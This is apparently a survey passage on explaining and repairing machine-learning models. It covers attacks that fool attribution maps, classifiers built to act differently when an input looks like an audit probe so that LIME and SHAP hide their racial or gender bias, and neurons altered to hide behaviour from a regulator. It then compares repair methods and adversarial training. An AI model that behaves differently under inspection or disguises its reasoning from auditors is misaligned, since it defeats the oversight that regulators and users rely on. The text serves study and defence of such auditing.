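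Ordinary adversarial examples often produce odd explanation maps that reveal the attack, so an attacker who wants a wrong answer may need to control the map too. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for small changes to images that would produce both a chosen wrong answer and a normal-looking map. They tested four kinds of explanation on two ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers gave the chosen wrong answer for 96% to 100% of the images, and the average overlap (IoU) between the new map and the original was above 0.5 in every case. The attack also produced normal-looking maps for a competition-winning classifier of skin conditions.

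In other tests, the researchers made the maps highlight a randomly placed patch instead. They suggest that these attacks work because each method captures only one aspect of the network's behaviour, such as its gradient or the activations in one layer.

### Models built to deceive

The owner of a model can deceive an auditor without changing the inputs. SHAP, another popular method, alters the input many times as LIME does, then assigns scores that add up to the difference between the model's answer and an average answer. The altered inputs often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminate on real records but rely on a harmless property when a record looks altered.

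The table shows how often this moved the explanation from race or gender to the harmless property. The last column gives the share of real records on which the classifier built to hide its bias in SHAP explanations made the same prediction as the openly biased one.

| Task | Attribute used | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement on real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
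| Predicting violent crime in US communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit decisions | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers designed to hide their bias from LIME agreed with the biased classifiers on every real record. Those designed to hide it from SHAP agreed less often, presumably because they misclassified some real records as altered.

An auditor could detect the bias in these classifiers without an explanation. The COMPAS classifier labels defendants as high or low risk almost entirely by race, so comparing its decisions on real records across racial groups would reveal the bias.

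Geirhos and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in feature visualisation. They added parts to an image classifier that made it treat photographs and artificial images differently, which let them make the visualisations of its last layer show any image they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. Replacing all of that layer's visualisations lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they made all 512 units in one layer have nearly identical visualisations, with no loss of accuracy.

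A company could in principle alter neurons this way to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that is a realistic threat. Because the altered neurons still respond normally to photographs, an auditor should be able to see what each one really detects by collecting the photographs that activate it most.

### Defences

Zhang and colleagues found that images designed to fool one kind of explanation rarely fooled another. They therefore suggest using several explanation methods together, but they did not test this, and they note that an attacker could target all the methods at once.

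Results with a different defence, feature squeezing, are a reason for caution. This defence simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Smoothing detected about 99% of the images from two versions of the attack. After the attack was adapted to this defence, smoothing detected only 17% of the images from one version and 3% from the other.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined LIME and SHAP by multiplying the two scores for each property. They repeated the COMPAS experiment, got nearly the same results as Slack and colleagues, and tested the combination on classifiers with the same disguise. They report that it was harder to fool than either method alone, but that it gradually failed as the classifiers became better at recognising altered records.

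They acknowledge that they didn't test the combination against a classifier designed to fool it, so the comparison isn't fair. Multiplying the scores also means that an attacker may need to fool only one of the two methods. In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, the attack changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0, and multiplying 0 by any SHAP score gives 0.

Zhang and colleagues had some success training an explanation method against attack. One of their four methods uses a separate network to produce the maps, and they trained it to give clearly different maps for attacked and ordinary images. The attacked images then stood out, while the maps of ordinary images hardly changed. This approach can't protect a plain gradient map, because the map comes from a fixed formula with nothing to train. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest changing the classifier instead, so that its gradient varies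 less between similar inputs.

### Confirming a suspicion

Because of these failures, an explanation that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model or its training data is sound. A suspicious explanation is more useful because it gives a developer something specific to test. If a map highlights the cloud above a truck, the developer can replace the cloud with clear sky. If the model's output is still "trailer truck", the cloud was not necessary for that prediction. Such tests confirmed that the copyright tag affected predictions but found that the garbage truck watermark had little effect.

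The altered inputs should look real because editing can leave artefacts, and because implausible values could make Slack and colleagues' classifiers switch to the innocuous predictions that hide their bias.

Once a cue is confirmed, a developer can count how often it appears in the training data, whether or not the explanation is right. A developer who removes a list of influential examples and retrains the model should also retrain it with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead. If both changes affect the model's mistake equally, the developer has not found the cause of the mistake.

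## Whether repairing what was found hardens the model

The simplest repair for the invented horse classifier is to set the tag's weight to zero. A car with a tag then scores −2.5 instead of 0.5, so an attacker gains nothing by pasting one on. But every horse scores −0.5, with or without a tag, and the classifier misses them all. Its accuracy on the test set of 100 horses and 100 cars falls from 98% to 50%. The classifier still detects the shape of a horse, but the shape alone doesn't raise the score to the threshold. Raising the constant from −2.5 to −1 would fix that, since horses would then score 1 and cars −1.

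A repair therefore has to stop the model from using the cue and make it rely on the real evidence. Researchers usually test both on images where the cue suggests the wrong answer, such as tagged cars and untagged horses. An attacker who pastes in a known cue creates the same kind of image, so a model that does well on these images should resist that attack, though it may still be vulnerable to others.

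### Retraining on better data

When a label is wrong, a developer can correct it and retrain, much as Xiao and Aranguri did when they swapped the responses in preference pairs. A spurious cue is harder to fix because every label may be right. The developer could delete every image that contains the cue, but Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards whatever else the model could learn from those images.

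The alternative is to balance the groups, where a group is a combination of class and cue, such as "car with a tag". Delzer and Bender describe three ways to do this:

- Last-layer retraining (deep feature reweighting, or DFR) takes the same number of examples from each group and retrains only the network's final layer on them. It assumes that the network already detects the real evidence and only weighs it wrongly, like the horse classifier before the change to its constant.
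- Worst-group training (Group DRO) keeps all the examples but gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. A large network can defeat this by memorising its few tagged cars and using the tag everywhere else, so the method needs strong weight decay or early stopping.
- Counterfactual retraining (counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD) creates new examples. An image generator changes each training image as little as possible, while keeping it realistic, until the model changes its answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the class has really changed. If the generator only added a tag to a car, the image joins the training set as a correctly labelled car with a tag.

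The first two methods need to know which images contain the cue. Counterfactual retraining doesn't, because the generator reveals the cue by changing it.

### Removing the cue inside the network

Anders and colleagues developed two repairs that work on a network's activations. Both start with a linear probe that separates images of one class with the cue from images of the same class without it. The probe gives a direction v, of length 1, that should represent the cue. The first repair, projection, fixes the activations along that direction at their average for images without the cue:

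a′ = a + ((z − a) · v) v

Here a is the image's activations and z is the average. If v is (1, 0) and z is (0.2, 0.6), an image with activations (0.9, 0.5) gets (0.2, 0.5) instead. The later layers no longer receive information about whether the cue was there. Projection involves no training, so the network doesn't learn to use anything else. The researchers say it won't improve generalisation because the weights don't adapt.

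The second repair adds the cue to random training examples from every class and continues training. The cue no longer predicts the class, so training favours other evidence. The researchers tried this on networks that had learned to associate a colour with one handwritten digit. All the networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary test digits, but some fell to about 10% when every test digit had the colour. After the repair, all did nearly as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

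On ImageNet, the benefit of the repair depended on how much the cue had affected the network. When the researchers added the jigsaw cutting pattern to every test image, the repaired network was about 50% accurate, while the accuracy of a network given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images collapsed. The repair also clearly helped with the Chinese characters from photographs of cartons. It made almost no difference with the garbage truck watermark, which had hardly affected the network.

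The researchers also tried projection on the skin photographs, again simulating sticking plasters by adding the probe's direction to the activations. At one layer, projection raised the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.96. But the repair suppresses the same direction that the simulation adds, so a good result was almost certain. The result doesn't show how the repaired network would classify a photograph of a cancer beside a real plaster.

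A probe needs examples with and without the cue, and sometimes these aren't available. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created such a case by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses on short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender therefore predicted the labels as well as profession did. The researchers' repair, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders to split the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, into features. They estimated how much switching off each feature would change the classifier's loss and used the estimates to select 67 features to inspect. People looked at the text that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. The researchers then switched off those 55.

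They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored against the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four the classifier labeled least accurately.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
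| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features off, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining on the original one-sided biographies still helped, presumably because the features that would have let the classifier rely on gender again had been turned off. The repaired classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, a strong result for a method that used no labelled counterexamples. But the people who judged the features had designed the test and knew that gender was the cue. They also tried to judge neurons in the same way but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

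*Dyslexify*, the defence for CLIP by Hufe and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to the attention heads that carry information about written words. The drawback is that writing is sometimes good evidence of what an image shows, so a model that ignores the word "taxi" on a sticky note may also ignore it on the roof of a taxi.

### Penalising reliance on the cue

Developers can also discourage a model from using the cue while it trains. In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed a penalty that makes a model "right for the right reasons". Someone marks the parts of each training image that shouldn't matter, and training then minimises the usual loss plus

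λ × ‖∇ₓL ∘ M‖²

L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. M is a mask that is 1 in the marked area and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies the mask and the gradient element by element. The penalty is the sum of the squared results, and λ sets its weight.

This penalty can be small even when the model relies heavily on the cue. In the horse classifier, with the usual logistic loss, the gradient for the tag is its weight, 3, times the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. For a tagged horse the gap is only about 0.08, so the penalty is about 0.05 before multiplying by λ. For a tagged car the penalty would be about 3.5, but the training data has hardly any tagged cars.

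Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, use a version based on the gradient of the score f for the predicted class:

(|∇ₓf| · M) / (‖∇ₓf‖ × ‖M‖)

They changed the formula because gradients vary so much in deep networks. The new version also removes the problem in the horse example. It gives 3/√(2² + 3²), or 0.83, for a tagged horse, however confident the classifier is.

Marking thousands of images by hand is slow, so Pahde and colleagues automated it. They trained a linear probe to detect the cue, made an attribution map of the probe's output, and turned the map into a mask. They then tested several repairs on three networks trained to recognise skin conditions. The researchers had planted one of the cues by printing the words "Clever Hans" on some training photographs of a single class. They retrained only the last layers of each network, then tested it on ordinary photographs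 and on photographs that all had the words. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Test photographs | No repair | Penalty | Projection | Adding the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | With the words | 19.1 | 32.4 | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 86.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | With the words | 35.6 | 75.7 | 34.4 | 45.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 89.5 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
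| EfficientNet-B0 | With the words | 30.2 | 65.9 | 29.8 | 79.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Ordinary | 90.8 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 87.3 |

The penalty helped all three networks, while projection helped none. The largest gains came with some loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. ResNet-18 became 40 points more accurate on photographs with the words but almost 5 points less accurate on ordinary ones. VGG-16 remained easy to fool, and the researchers think that retraining only its last layers was not enough to undo its reliance on such a strong cue.

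The gains on real plasters were much smaller. The penalty raised VGG-16's accuracy on photographs with a pasted plaster from 71.5% to 74.4% and left EfficientNet-B0's at 80.1%. Plasters had done less damage than the planted words, so there was less to gain. A pasted plaster can also cover part of the skin condition, and no repair could restore that lost evidence.

The attribution maps would have been a poor guide to which repair had worked. Adding the cue raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on photographs with the words from 30.2% to 79.4%, yet the share of the map that fell on the words rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Anders and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which training changes a network's maps without changing what it uses, so a penalty on the map doesn't guarantee a repair. Testing on altered images is a better way to catch both errors.

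Penalising an area of the image doesn't help when the cue has no specific location, such as an overall tint. A later method, RR-ClArC, therefore penalises the network's sensitivity to changes in its activations along the cue's direction. The penalty is (∇ₐf · v)², where v is again the direction from a probe.

### Five repairs compared

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of these repairs under deliberately difficult conditions. They used five image datasets, each with two classes and one cue:

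| Dataset | What the model should recognise | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | How opaque a watermark is |
| Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender |
| Tissue (Camelyon17) | Breast cancer in a tissue sample | Tint that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

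The researchers made two versions of each of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has the cue and 2% of the other does. In the asymmetric version, half of one class has the cue and 2% of the other does. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings, with only 8 training images and 2 validation images from each minority group. The follicle dataset was too small to rearrange this way. Its natural imbalance is milder, and its smallest training group has 93 images.

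The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on each version and then tried to repair each model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. For these results, the researchers provided information about which images had the cue to every method that needed it.

| Dataset | No repair | Counterfactual | Direction penalty | Projection | Worst group | Last layer |
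|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
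| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Counterfactual retraining did best on six of the nine. It was the only method that helped much on the blond dataset, where the cue is a person's gender and has no simple visual form. The three methods based on interpretation (counterfactual retraining, the direction penalty and projection) generally did better than the two that don't use the model's internals.

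One reason to discount some of this lead is that Bender helped to develop counterfactual retraining. Another is that the teacher in these experiments was a second model, which the researchers had trained on balanced data, rather than a human expert. A developer who had such a model could use it instead of the faulty one. A human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 altered images for each dataset, four for every training and validation image.

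The comparison also put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend using examples that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse 32 training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so retraining had almost no error to learn from. On the follicle data, with 93 images per group, last-layer retraining nearly matched counterfactual retraining on average and beat it on the worst group (70.8% against 66.7%). Finding more counterexamples may therefore help as much as improving the repair method. Interpretation-based methods have a clearer advantage where counterexamples are very scarce, as they can be in medicine.

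Counterfactual retraining failed on the asymmetric tissue dataset, where average accuracy did not change and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated images but could not find the reason, because it takes a specialist to recognise a wrong picture of cancerous tissue. Some successful repairs also left a large weakness. On the symmetric smiling dataset, the repaired model classified only 51.2% of its worst group correctly, so an attacker who could control the watermark would still fool it about half the time on those faces.

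### Repairs without known cue labels

Developers rarely know in advance which images contain a cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the test with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to outline most of the groups by hand.

SpRAy labelled simple cues much more accurately than complex ones. Its labels were nearly perfect for background brightness, but the researchers got no usable labels for gender. For some faces, SpRAy grouped the photographs by background colour, and in one tissue dataset it picked out a few images with a black bar across them. Both may be spurious cues that a developer might want to find, but finding them did not help repair the one under test. In the smiling photographs, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group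 belonged there.

Poor labels hurt the direction penalty most. On the follicles, the repaired model's average accuracy fell from 79.8% with true labels to 68.8% with SpRAy's, below the 72.5% without any repair. Projection was less powerful but more reliable, and improved the model on all five datasets.

Even with correct labels, it was hard to tell whether a repair had worked. With two validation images in a minority group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For the asymmetric blond dataset, projection at the network's first layer did best on the validation images, but projection at the sixth did best on the much larger test set. On the follicles, the researchers chose a version that scored 76.6% on the test set over one that would have scored 81.1%. The problem was worst for the methods with the most settings to tune, since each extra setting is another chance to find a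 version that gets two images right by luck.

### Effects on other cues

Each of those datasets had one designated cue, but real collections have several, and repairing one may leave the model relying on the others as before or even more heavily. Pahde and colleagues used the penalty to correct a VGG-16 network's reliance on three cues in the skin photographs, first ink marks on the skin, then plasters, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network wouldn't relearn the earlier cues.

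| Repaired so far | Accuracy with ink marks | With plasters | With rulers | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 80.1% |
| Ink marks | 72.2% | 72.6% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Ink marks and plasters | 72.3% | 74.6% | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| All three | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

Most of the improvement for each cue came from the repair aimed at that cue. After the first two repairs, an attacker could still mislead the network with a ruler as easily as before. The researchers found no sign that the network had started relying on a new cue, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. But they retrained only the last layers, and they warn that new biases might appear if correcting a stronger cue requires retraining more of the network.

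A repair can also remove more than the cue. Anders and colleagues applied projection to a network that classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of a man. They computed the collar's direction from photographs of men with and without collars. Men with collars also tended to have visible ears, so the direction included ears too. After the repair, the network relied less on collars in photographs of men, but more on them in some photographs of women. The proportion of wrong answers that projection corrected was larger than the proportion of right answers it made wrong. Overall accuracy still fell, because the network had been 94% accurate and so had many more right answers than wrong ones.

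A direction computed from one class may therefore not describe the same cue in another class. A developer would need to test the repair on women with collars, the group it was meant to help, but the dataset has few photographs of them.

### Training on attacks

None of these repairs deals with attacks that have no simple description, such as small changes to many pixels. The usual defence against those is adversarial training, and interpretation can help by making attacks easier to find.

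Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tested this with a classifier meant to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They paid people to write harmful continuations that the classifier would miss, and added these to the training data. Some attackers had a tool that marked the words that most influenced the classifier's answer. The table gives the average time a person needed to find one successful attack.

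| | Before training on attacks | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training on the attacks roughly doubled the time attackers needed to beat the classifier, both with and without the tool, and the classifier did no worse on ordinary text. This is direct evidence that a repair made a model harder to attack, even when attackers could see which words mattered to the repaired model. But attackers with the tool still succeeded in under half an hour, only slightly longer than attackers without it had needed to beat the original classifier. The researchers also trained and tested the classifier on the same kinds of attack, so the times may not apply to other kinds.

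Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine adversarial training with a penalty on explanations. They argue that each leaves a gap that the other can fill. A model that looks only at the right part of an image can still give way to small changes in that part, and a model that resists small changes can still rely on the background. Their method, EGAT, attacks each training image x with projected gradient descent to produce x*, then minimises

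L + λ₁[KL(f(x) ‖ f(x*)) + λ₄‖Φ(x) − Φ(x*)‖] + λ₂ × BCE(Φ(x), M) + λ₃ × R

L is the ordinary classification loss. KL measures how much the model's predicted probabilities f change under the attack, and Φ is a GradCAM map. The terms in square brackets therefore penalise changes in the prediction or its explanation. BCE measures the mismatch between the map and a mask M of the area that should matter. R is a term based on mixtures of training images.

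Chen and colleagues tested their method on eight datasets with spurious cues or shifts between training and test conditions. They report 37% higher accuracy under attack than competing methods and higher accuracy on unaltered images, with 16% more training time. The gain on unaltered images is unusual, since adversarial training lowered accuracy on such images in Crawford and colleagues' experiments.

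How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker knows, as Zhang and colleagues found when they adapted their attack to get past image smoothing. EGAT has no such filter to bypass. Its whole defence is in the model's weights, so an attacker who follows the trained model's gradients is already attacking the defence. But the extra penalties may have made the gradients less useful to an attacker while leaving the images that fool the model just as close to the originals. Attacks that use no gradients, or that are built using a second model, could test for this.
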